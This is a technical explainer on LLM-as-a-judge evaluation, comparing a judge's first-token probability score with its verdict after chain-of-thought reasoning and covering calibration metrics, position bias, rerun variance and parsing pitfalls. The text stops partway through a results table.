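# When a judge model's snap score and its reasoned verdict disagree: which one to trust

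## Two ways to read a verdict from the same judge

A judge model is a language model that grades text, usually an answer written by another model. It receives a question, one or more answers and some criteria, and returns a score or a preference. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and costly and many tasks, such as writing a travel post or explaining inflation to a child, have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic account of the practice. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with 58 expert labellers, most of them graduate students, on 80 two-turn questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller on 85% of votes, while two humans agreed on 81%.

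A judge model's snap score is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts before it writes any reasoning. Its reasoned verdict is the conclusion it states after reasoning in text. When the model judges the same answers both ways, the two presumably agree most of the time. An item on which they favour different outcomes is a disputed item, and somebody has to decide which reading to use.

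Most judge prompts take one of two forms. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems, but that single grades can miss a small difference between two good answers and may shift when the judge model changes. With 20 systems, each question needs 190 pairwise comparisons but only 20 single grades. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to check against. Pairwise judges also tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second, so evaluators usually run each pair in both orders.

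Disputed items occur in both formats. Two single grades, one for each answer, give a preference as soon as somebody compares them.

### From logits to a snap score

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

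P(token i) = exp(logit i) / Σⱼ exp(logit j)

Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 10 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

To get a snap score, the prompt asks for a verdict and nothing else, and the person running the judge reads the probabilities at the position where the verdict belongs. The vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens and only a few of them are verdicts, so the usual step is to add up the probability on each verdict's tokens and divide by the total for all verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that answers yes or no. In the pairwise case it reads:

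P(A) = (probability on tokens meaning A) / (probability on tokens meaning A + probability on tokens meaning B)

The division hides how unlikely the model was to write either A or B. If the token for A has a probability of 0.033 and the token for B has 0.020, P(A) is 0.62, although the model would write something else about 95% of the time. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) therefore treat reading the first token and parsing a generated response as two different operations, though people often report them under one name.

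A one-word verdict loses most of the information in the judge's probability. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.51 and a judge that gives it 0.99 will usually both print "A". *Auditing the Judge* describes the printed verdict as a one-bit degradation of the probability.

Scores on a scale work the same way, except that there are more tokens to look at. The probabilities over all the possible scores form a score distribution, and there are two common ways to boil it down to one number. The mode is the single most likely score, which is what the judge prints if it always writes its most likely token. The mean weights each score by its probability. Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

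| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.15 |
| Second answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.38 |

By the mode the two answers tie. By the mean the second is slightly better.

*G-EVAL* (2023), by Liu, Iter and colleagues, introduced the weighted average to this field as part of a method for grading summaries and dialogue. They found that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often accounted for most of the grades, and that models kept returning whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both tendencies produce ties. Their method therefore multiplies each permitted score s by its probability p(s) and adds the results, Σ p(s) × s. In their example, a summary gets 2.59 for coherence. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they drew 20 scores from it at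 temperature 1 (which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged) and used the frequencies as estimates. Each estimate was a multiple of 0.05, which is coarse but fine enough to break many ties.

With only two possible verdicts, the mean and the mode barely differ. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the mean is P(A), and the mode is whichever verdict has a probability above half. The difference matters more when the results from two presentation orders are combined. If A gets 0.62 in one order and 0.45 in the other, the printed verdicts are one for A and one for B, which is a tie, but the average is 0.535, which favours A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the mean more accurate than the mode in most of their comparisons.

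Snap scores are in everyday use. Villuri and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known automatic ranking of instruction-following models, computes its main win rate from the log-probabilities of a single output token.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In chain-of-thought judging, the prompt requires the model to write its reasoning, called a chain, before its verdict. The single-answer template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is typical. It has a line for step-by-step analysis, followed by a line for a whole number from 1 to 10.

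The order of those two lines matters because a language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so reasoning can change the score only if it comes first. If a judge prints "7" and then explains it, the 7 is still a snap score.

A chain of reasoning might help because it gives the model more computation. A snap score comes from one pass of the network over the prompt, while a chain of 300 tokens adds 300 passes, and the model can use its earlier intermediate results as it goes. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, each with the two answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the failures fell to 6. When it first solved the problem in a separate call and was then shown that solution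 as a reference, they fell to 3. Twenty judgments are few, and the model is old, but the gap between 6 and 3 is still instructive because GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own and went wrong only when the prompt included the wrong answers. In many cases its chain repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch.

Liu and colleagues describe G-Eval as using chain-of-thought, but the term refers here to a list of evaluation steps. The model writes the list once, from the task description and the criteria, and the same list goes into the prompt for every item. The judge then fills in a form marked "scores ONLY", so it gives its score without first reasoning about the particular summary. The G-Eval score is therefore a snap score in the sense used in this report, and G-Eval's results are not evidence about judges that reason over each item.

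### One pair, three numbers

Suppose a judge is comparing two answers to a question, A and B. When the prompt asks for the verdict alone, the judge's logits are 2.0 for the token "A" and 1.5 for "B". Exponentiating these gives 7.39 and 4.48, so the snap score for A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) = 0.62, which slightly favours A.

The same judge then gets the same pair with a prompt to reason first. It writes a paragraph, finds an error in A's arithmetic, and concludes that B is better. The post-reasoning probability, which is the probability of the token "B" at the position of the final verdict, is 0.999. Ten runs of the reasoning prompt with random sampling produce different chains of reasoning, six ending in B and four in A.

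The judge appears to favor A weakly in one reading and B with near certainty in the other, but the greater certainty is a bad reason for choosing B.

The 0.62 measures how the model divides its probability between the two verdict tokens when it has to answer immediately. Whether such a judge is right 62% of the time has to be tested separately.

The 0.999 is the probability of the token "B" given this particular chain of reasoning. When the chain ends by finding A's total wrong and B's right, the verdict is almost settled before the token is written. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports this problem from an attempt to use token probabilities to find signs of hesitation in a fact-checking judge. The judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, chose among four verdicts, one of which was that the evidence conflicts, and its required output put a reasoning field before the verdict field.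 Over 279 responses, the probability of the verdict it wrote had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge picked one side on a claim that the dataset labels as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token records a decision already made in the reasoning. A negligible probability for the alternative therefore cannot show that the judge never considered it.

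*The Cost of Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on vision-language models (which take images as well as text), shows a more extreme case of the same effect. In one experiment, a model reasons and answers over several rounds, with all its earlier reasoning and answers kept in its context. The log-probability of the first answer is clearly below zero. After one more round, the log-probabilities collapse towards zero, which means a probability of almost one, even though the only new input is the model's own earlier text.

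In the worked pair, each of the four chains that ended in A could well have shown 0.999 for A. The judge would then be nearly certain of opposite verdicts on the same pair, depending on which chain is read.

The six out of ten comes closest to the judge's overall leaning when it reasons, because it estimates how often the judge's reasoning arrives at B.

### How the chains add up

The relation between these figures is an ordinary identity of probability. For a given prompt,

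P(verdict) = Σ over chains of P(chain) × P(verdict given chain)

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) give this sum in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* for models that solve mathematics and coding problems, and it applies unchanged to judges. It runs over every chain of reasoning the model could have written. One completion shows only one chain, so, as they stress, it does not reveal an answer's total support across the others.

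Suppose that, of the ten sampled chains, the six that favor B each give B a probability of 0.999 and the four that favor A each give B 0.001. The average is (6 × 0.999 + 4 × 0.001) / 10, or just under 0.60. The probability can therefore be extreme in every chain even when the average is close to even. The 0.999 would be the judge's overall confidence in B only if practically every chain it might write favored B.

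There are too many possible chains to list, so in practice one samples them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the standard method of drawing several chains and taking a majority vote over their final answers. The vote share is an unbiased estimate of the sum, so its error is all variance. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows this, and also that the variance shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of samples. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many chains. If six out of ten chains choose B, a 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so ten chains don't establish that this judge leans towards B.

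Many set-ups, including that of Wang and colleagues, generate one chain of reasoning by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. That chain is reproducible, but it isn't a random sample of the chains the judge could produce, and it may end in the verdict that sampled chains would reach less often.

Snap and reasoned probabilities of 0.62 for A and 0.60 for B do not contradict each other, because the snap probability is not an estimate of the same sum. The identity holds for one fixed prompt, but these scores come from two prompts, one requesting a bare verdict and the other an analysis, so the laws of probability don't require them to agree. The scores would differ even if the wording were identical. Forcing a verdict at the first position isolates the term of the sum in which the chain is empty, and a model told to reason would almost never write an empty chain.

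*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much wording alone can change the token probability of an answer. The study covered question answering, not judging. Using five open models and four datasets, Kim and Kang kept each model's answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed and changed only the text before the answer. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a confidence figure. Their ranking by probability changed too, so no simple rescaling would align the two sets of figures. Most of the shift came from the instruction and little from the position of the answer. Verdict tokens such as "A" and "B" are shorter and more constrained than free answers, so the effect on a judge may well be smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to be zero.

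In the worked pair, the snap probability and the vote share may differ because the prompts differ, because reasoning changed the judge's verdict, or because of chance in sampling the chains. Chance alone could be the cause, since even if each chain had only a 0.38 probability of reaching B, equal to B's snap probability, B would still get six or more votes out of ten about 13% of the time.

### Measuring whether a confidence figure deserves belief

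None of the three numbers measures how often the judge is right. Measuring that requires items with known answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the small set of standard measures and their weaknesses. Each measure needs a confidence figure for every item and a label that marks the verdict as right or wrong. The confidence figure can be a snap probability, a post-reasoning probability, a vote share, or a stated confidence, which the judge writes out in words or numbers. These can behave very differently in the same model, so a calibration result means little unless readers know which one was used.

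A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 50 verdicts with 0.62 confidence, about 31 should be right. Calibration describes the whole set of verdicts, so it doesn't identify which 31 are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

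ECE = Σ over bins of (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.1. If another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. The ECE depends on the bin boundaries. It can also be zero when the confidence scores don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, as when a judge that is right 80% of the time reports 0.8 for every item.

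The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the worked pair, if A is the better answer, the snap reading scores (0.62 − 1)², about 0.14, while the reasoned verdict, with 0.999 on B, scores very nearly 1. If B is better, the snap reading scores 0.62², about 0.38, and the reasoned verdict scores almost 0. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is best only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so reporting 0.8 for everything no longer gets a perfect score.

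AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. If two right verdicts have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6, the right verdict has higher confidence in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, a judge whose confidences are far too high can still have an excellent AUROC if they are even higher when it is right.

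Accuracy, ECE and AUROC can disagree, most obviously for the probability a judge gives after reasoning. For example, a judge might end every chain of reasoning with a confidence of exactly 0.999 and be right on 80% of items. Its accuracy would be respectable, but its ECE would be about 0.2, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because constant confidence can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Its reasoned verdict might still be the better one to follow on a disputed item. Conversely, a snap score might be right less often but be a better guide to when it is likely to be wrong.

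Overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between the two readings either. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the items where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the reasoned verdict is right on 60 of those and the snap score on 40. Their accuracy differs by only two percentage points across the whole set, but by 20 points on the disputed pairs. The 20-point difference is the relevant one for deciding which reading to trust when they disagree.

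## Obtaining both readings and ruling out a false disagreement

Some disagreements between the snap score and the reasoned verdict are artefacts of how the two readings were obtained. The judge may have reasoned before giving its "snap" score, or may have been about to write something other than a verdict when the score was taken. The order of the answers may have determined one of the readings, or a second run might have given a different result. Testing for these faults requires no labelled items and takes anywhere from a single trial request to about ten extra judgments per item.

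### Whether the model offers a snap score at all

A snap score requires a way to switch reasoning off and access to token probabilities, which most interfaces call logprobs because they come as logarithms. Many of the strongest commercial models now lack one or both.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must omit logprobs from a request unless its reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it replies, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, so their token probabilities are presumably unavailable. A model that accepts "none" can in principle supply both readings, because the prompt can still ask for written reasoning before the verdict.

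Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that requests sent to Claude models in OpenAI's format have their logprobs settings ignored and that the returned field is always empty. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models in July 2025 (Dong, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, 2025) but has since withdrawn them from at least one generation. When a developer asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. Gemini 4 has to be tested separately. Open-weight models remain the safest choice for this purpose, since anyone who runs one on their own hardware can read every logit at every position.

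Logprobs can fail even where an interface offers them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it had written but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. This is a serious problem for a judge, because a snap score needs the probabilities of both A and B. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer got empty logprobs whenever the request enforced a JSON schema, a fixed output structure that many judge pipelines use. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported losing the feature from one day to the next. A trial request with the exact settings of the real run will catch the first two problems, but the only protection against the third is to collect all the snap scores in one go.

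If a model's token probabilities are unavailable but users can switch its reasoning off, they can ask for a bare verdict many times and use the frequencies of the answers instead, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. If reasoning stays on, they cannot get a snap score. GPT-6.2 Astra may print a single letter, but it reasons first, so the letter is a reasoned verdict even though OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning. Claude 5 models also reason by default.

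Taking the snap score from a different model is a poor substitute for getting it from the judge itself. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of answers, and their majority verdicts agreed on only 22. If one model's snap score conflicts with another's reasoned verdict, the conflict may only reflect a difference between the models.

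Switching reasoning off does not guarantee that a model stops reasoning, either. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions with built-in reasoning off, or at its minimum for a model that could not turn it off. Another model, GPT-5.5, then labelled whether the text before each answer contained a real step of inference. Its labels matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. Adding an instruction to answer directly, without any reasoning, reduced the share of replies with visible inference but did not eliminate it:

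| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, plus instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

None of these tasks involved judging. A pairwise verdict is like a two-option multiple-choice question, so the middle row is probably the closest guide, but the subject also matters. Within one set of four-option questions, models produced the most visible inference on science and mathematics. A judge comparing two solutions to an algebra problem may well start working through the algebra even when the prompt asks for only one letter.

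The opposite failure, in which a model asked to reason gives only a verdict, also occurs. When Lei and colleagues told models to think step by step with built-in reasoning still off, most went back to reasoning in their visible text, but GPT-5.4 mostly kept giving bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In that setting, its "reasoned verdict" would have been a second snap score under a different prompt. Both failures are easy to find by counting the replies to the bare-verdict prompt that contain anything besides a verdict and the replies to the reasoning prompt that contain no reasoning.

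### Whether the judge would have opened with a verdict

Villuri and colleagues use the term forced read for comparing the logits of "A" and "B" whether or not the model was about to write either. Some evaluation software does this by scoring only the permitted verdicts. Constrained decoding does it by blocking every other token, so the model has to print a verdict. Developers like both methods because they never produce an unreadable reply, but for the same reason they hide how often the model was not about to give a verdict.

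Villuri and colleagues measured how much harm this does with five small open-weight judges: Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly technical questions, and 419 from LLMBar, which tests how well short answers follow instructions. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, with a prompt requiring exactly one character. For the forced read, the researchers took whichever verdict token had the larger logit. For comparison, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and extracted the verdict from the text. They called a pair compliant if the judge's most likely first token, out of its whole vocabulary, was a verdict in both orders.

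Compliance ranged from 50.6% to 100% and couldn't be predicted from the model alone. Qwen3-8B was compliant on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the labels were X and Y, 66.1% with A and B, and 67.6% with 1 and 2. On LLMBar, with X and Y, it was compliant on every pair. Qwen3-4B had a higher compliance rate on JudgeBench than either the smaller or the larger Qwen3 model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 99.8% on JudgeBench, but in an earlier study with a multiple-choice prompt, it produced a valid first token only 9.5% of the time. A compliance rate measured for one combination of prompt, model and dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different combination.

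On the 924 non-compliant pairs, the forced read produced a position flip (the judge picking the same slot after the answers swap places) 89.7% of the time. The verdicts extracted from generated text flipped on 47.5% of the same pairs, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval 36.5 to 46.7). The forced read chose the first slot on 827 of the 829 pairs where it flipped. When these judges were not ready to give a verdict, the verdict-token logits reflected little except which answer came first.

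The two methods' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, and by 6.7 points at most. When a judge picks the first slot in both orders of a pair, it is right in exactly one of them, so it scores 50% on such pairs. The generated verdicts were also near chance on these pairs, which helps explain why the difference was small.

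When sorting disputed items, though, a forced read does more harm than the accuracy figures show. If the snap score always favours the first slot and the reasoned verdict consistently favours one answer, the two will conflict in one order and agree in the other. A person who runs only one order will record a dispute on roughly half of such pairs, even though the snap score has no preference between the answers. It is better to mark these items as having no snap score. Their reasoned verdicts are also somewhat suspect, since a flip rate of 47.5% is about what tossing a coin for each order would give. But that figure comes from judges told to write one character, and a prompt that invites reasoning might do better.

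The pooled result describes only the three Qwen3 judges, because Llama contributed one non-compliant pair and Phi eighteen. No judge was larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may comply more often or favour the first slot less when they don't. It is easy to check a particular judge, since the check takes one forward pass for each order and needs no labels.

A judge that complies by opening with a verdict can still reverse it in the text that follows. Villuri and colleagues let four judges continue writing on 300 compliant pairs each and compared the opening letter with the final verdict. Among cases with a readable verdict, the two differed in 5.5% for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. Typically, the judge opened with X and then reasoned that Y was better. These are real disputed items, because the judge's reasoning overturned a verdict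 it had already given. The reversal rate was unrelated to compliance. Phi-3.5-mini opened with a verdict on 97.1% of JudgeBench pairs and still had nearly the highest reversal rate of the four.

Villuri and colleagues also propose a two-step procedure for people who want only one verdict per item. It reads the first token, accepts it if it is a verdict, and otherwise lets the judge write. Across the ten combinations, this avoided 85.5% of the generations, and the accepted letters differed from the written verdict on 0 to 5.5% of compliant pairs. The procedure is unsuitable for comparing the two readings because it produces a snap score for some items and a generated verdict for others. Its first step can still identify items that have no snap score.

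Another possible remedy is prefilling, in which the developer writes the opening of the model's reply so that a verdict has to come next. Villuri and colleagues mention it but did not test it, and Lei and colleagues got discouraging results when they started the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an open answer box. Compared with just switching reasoning off, this lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 59.9% on multiple-choice questions and from 83.9% to 74.7% on yes-or-no questions. Some of the loss may come from replies that left the box empty or corrected the answer later, because only the first boxed answer counted. Even so, prefilling can make a model more likely to output a verdict without making that verdict a considered one.

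### Swapping the answers and averaging

Position bias affects compliant judges too. Llama-3.1-8B opened with a verdict on nearly every JudgeBench pair, but flipped on 58% of them when the order of the answers was swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar and found that the more accurate ones flipped less (the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957). Flip rates ranged from 32% for Qwen3-1.7B down to between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax releases. The most recent of those releases still changed its verdict on about one pair in seven.

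Averaging each answer's probability over the two orders can remove this bias. Suppose the order adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds (the logarithm of P(A) / P(B)) of whichever answer comes first, and that the judge's log-odds for A would otherwise be s. Then:

- with A first, the log-odds for A are s + b
- with B first, the log-odds for A are s − b

The bias cancels out, so the average is s. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives a slightly different number but always the same winner, as long as b is the same in both orders.

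In the earlier worked pair, the snap score was 0.62 for A, while the written reasoning favoured B. Suppose the judge gave that score with A first, and gives A only 0.26 with B first. The log-odds are 0.49 and −1.05, which average to −0.28, or a probability of 0.43 for A. The plain average of the two probabilities is 0.44. Either way, the combined snap score leans slightly towards B and agrees with the reasoning. The gap between the orders implies a bonus of 0.77 in log-odds for whichever answer comes first, much larger than the 0.28 preference for B.

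Averaging the snap scores from both orders works well when position bias is moderate but badly when it is extreme. If the judge gives the first slot 0.97 in one order and 0.96 in the other, one answer averages 0.505, and a lead that small may be only numerical noise. The reasoned verdict also needs an equal number of runs in each order. If it changes with the order, there is no stable reasoned verdict for the snap score to contradict. Swapping doubles the number of runs needed for both readings.

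### Rerunning the judge

To measure how often a sampled verdict changes, Yagubyan ran each of the 29 comparisons 50 times on each judge. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the item's most common outcome. The median item had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of items exceeded 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because ties counted as a third outcome.

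These figures probably overstate the variation from rerunning alone, because Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs. A perfectly repeatable judge with a strong position bias would therefore appear unstable. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in OpenAI's systems, but answer order could account for some of it if it was also randomised in those runs.

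The test may be a fair guide to disputed items in another respect. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the judges graded 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Disputed items are probably close calls too, so their rerun rates may be nearer to those of the unstable items than to the median.

Lowering the temperature is often no longer possible. OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when reasoning is on, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any value below 1. DeepSeek's V4 models accept the setting in reasoning mode, but according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, it has no effect. Where temperature 0 is available, it mostly hides the variation.

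A snap score computed from logits involves no sampling, so one reading in each order is normally enough. The reasoning prompt needs more, and ten runs, five in each order, is a workable minimum. If the judge had no preference, nine or more of the ten runs would agree about 2% of the time, and eight or more about 11% of the time. Agreement in nine runs is therefore reasonable evidence of a settled reasoned verdict, but agreement in only eight is not. Even with the nine-run threshold, about two in every 100 items on which the judge is undecided will appear settled by chance.

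Rerunning only the disputed items saves money but introduces a bias. Some disagreements will disappear because the first run was a fluke, but flukes that happened to match the snap score will go unnoticed because those items aren't rerun. Rerunning a small random sample of agreed items shows how common such flukes are.

Running the reasoning prompt twice on every item and counting how often the verdicts differ takes less compute and checks the dataset as a whole. If every item had two possible verdicts and a 13.6% chance of receiving the less common one on each run, the two runs would differ on 2 × 0.136 × 0.864, or about 23% of items. The figure would be somewhat lower if the instability were concentrated in a few items. If the snap score conflicts with the reasoned verdict on 20% of items, the conflict might therefore reflect only the judge's ordinary variation between runs.

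In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the items, it took 15 runs to reach 90%. However, a stable verdict isn't necessarily accurate. If all ten runs favor B, the judge reliably reaches that verdict through reasoning, but B may still be the worse answer. Yang and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar tended to be right or wrong together, with correlations between their errors of at least 0.94. A majority vote of five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

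### Parsing, labels and criteria

The remaining causes are in the software and the prompts. Finding them takes few new judgments and about an hour of reading raw outputs, so it makes sense to look for them before paying for reruns.

A parser, the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text, can fail without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate LLMBar items, and in some pairings the final verdicts were about 30 percentage points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But their code recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and they hadn't logged how often that happened, so they decline to credit the debate with the improvement. The same default in a judging pipeline would create a disagreement on every unreadable item where the snap score favours B, and it would look like a bias towards the first slot.

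Long reasoning makes unreadable verdicts more likely. Some judgments produced no verdict within 500 tokens, so Villuri and colleagues reran them with a limit of 1,500. This resolved 95% of these cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for Qwen3-1.7B. A model with hidden reasoning can use all its tokens before it prints anything, and OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Searching the text for the letter "A" or "B" is unreliable because a judge names both answers repeatedly as it compares them. Villuri and colleagues searched for explicit statements of a decision instead.

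Labels can also create a false disagreement. "A" is also an English word, so a high probability on it may come from the start of a sentence such as "A closer look shows". Letting the judge generate a few more tokens will reveal this. When the order of the answers is swapped, the code has to map positions back to answers for both the snap score and the reasoned verdict. If it does this for only one, the two will appear to disagree on nearly every clear-cut item in the swapped order.

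The two prompts may also give the judge different tasks. If the judge has to pick the better answer under one prompt but check the facts first under the other, a charming answer with an error can win under the first and lose under the second, and both verdicts can be correct. Small differences in wording can also change the verdict. Yagubyan tried two supposedly equivalent prompts on ten items with both judges, and the majority outcome changed in 5 of the 20 cases. One of those prompts also included step-by-step instructions, so reasoning may have caused some of the changes. The safest design keeps the two prompts identical except for the line specifying what the judge should write.

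The snap and reasoned readings also need to use the same format. In Yagubyan's data, the judges often picked a clear winner in pairwise comparison even though their average grades for the two answers differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. If the snap reading grades each answer separately and the reasoned reading compares them, a disagreement could come from the format as well as from the reasoning. The same problem arises if only one prompt allows a tie.

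| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prints one letter, but the interface returns no probabilities | Hidden reasoning, or no access to logprobs | Send one trial request with reasoning off |
| The snap score favours the first slot in both orders | Forced read, or strong position bias | See whether the most likely first token is a verdict |
| The readings conflict in one order only | Position bias | Average each reading over both orders |
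| The reasoned verdict changes between runs | Sampling variation | Run it ten times, five in each order, and look for nine that agree |
| Reasoned verdicts favour A among very long or cut-off replies | Parser default, or too few tokens | Count unreadable replies and raise the token limit |
| Nearly every clear-cut item conflicts after the swap | Slots not translated back into answers | Try a pair with an obvious winner in both orders |
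| The written reasons rest on a criterion missing from the snap prompt | Two different questions | Reuse the reasoning prompt, changing only the output line |

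## Where reasoning makes the verdict more accurate and where it does not

Once those faults are removed, the remaining disagreements are real differences between the two readings. The most direct evidence on which one to trust comes from running the same judge with and without reasoning. On mathematics, two teams found large gains from reasoning. A third found that most judges did better when limited to ten tokens, but its judges had the correct answer in the prompt.

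All three teams scored the judge's printed verdict and ignored the probabilities behind it, so their results apply to which verdict a snap score favors, but not to how strongly the score favors it.

### From an average gap to a disputed item

Researchers usually report accuracy over all items, but any gap between the two readings comes from the disputed ones. With two possible verdicts, a short formula converts one into the other. Let d be the share of items on which the readings disagree, and p the share of those on which the more accurate reading is right. Exactly one reading is right on each disputed item, so the gap in accuracy, g, is

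g = d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1)

which rearranges to

p = 1/2 + g / (2d)

When the snap score and the reasoned verdict differ in accuracy by 4 percentage points, the more accurate one is right on 70% of disputed items if the two disagree on 10% of all items, but on only 55% if they disagree on 40%.

In *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on science questions rather than judging, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.9 points and Hunyuan-7B's by 13.0. Yet Hunyuan's reasoned answer was less trustworthy in a dispute than Qwen's. Among questions that exactly one mode got right, the reasoned answer was right on 73% for Hunyuan and 91% for Qwen. Hunyuan still gained more accuracy because it had many more such questions, 28% of the total against Qwen's 12%.

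Most papers on judges give g and leave out d, but the error rates put limits on it. It can't be smaller than g. It also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every disputed item is an error for one of the readings. Putting that largest value of d into the formula gives a floor:

p ≥ error rate of the worse reading / sum of the two error rates

If one reading is wrong on 20% of items and the other on 10%, the more accurate one is right on at least two-thirds of the items where they disagree. The share is exactly two-thirds only if the two readings are never wrong on the same item. One model judging the same item twice will surely repeat some mistakes, so the true share should be higher.

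The formula does not hold if the judge can declare a tie or returns unreadable replies, because both readings can then be wrong in different ways. It also does not account for why the readings disagree. Some disagreements in the published data must be sampling flukes that reruns would remove. If flukes favour each reading about equally, removing them lowers d without changing g, so the better reading deserves somewhat more trust on the disagreements that remain.

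### Choosing between two answers without a reference

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models. Qwen3 has a built-in reasoning mode that the user can turn on or off, so the same weights can supply both verdicts. The benchmark was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer carries the label "better". It has four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and one called reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the wording of the prompt was the same in both modes. Accuracy without and then with reasoning was as follows:

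| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
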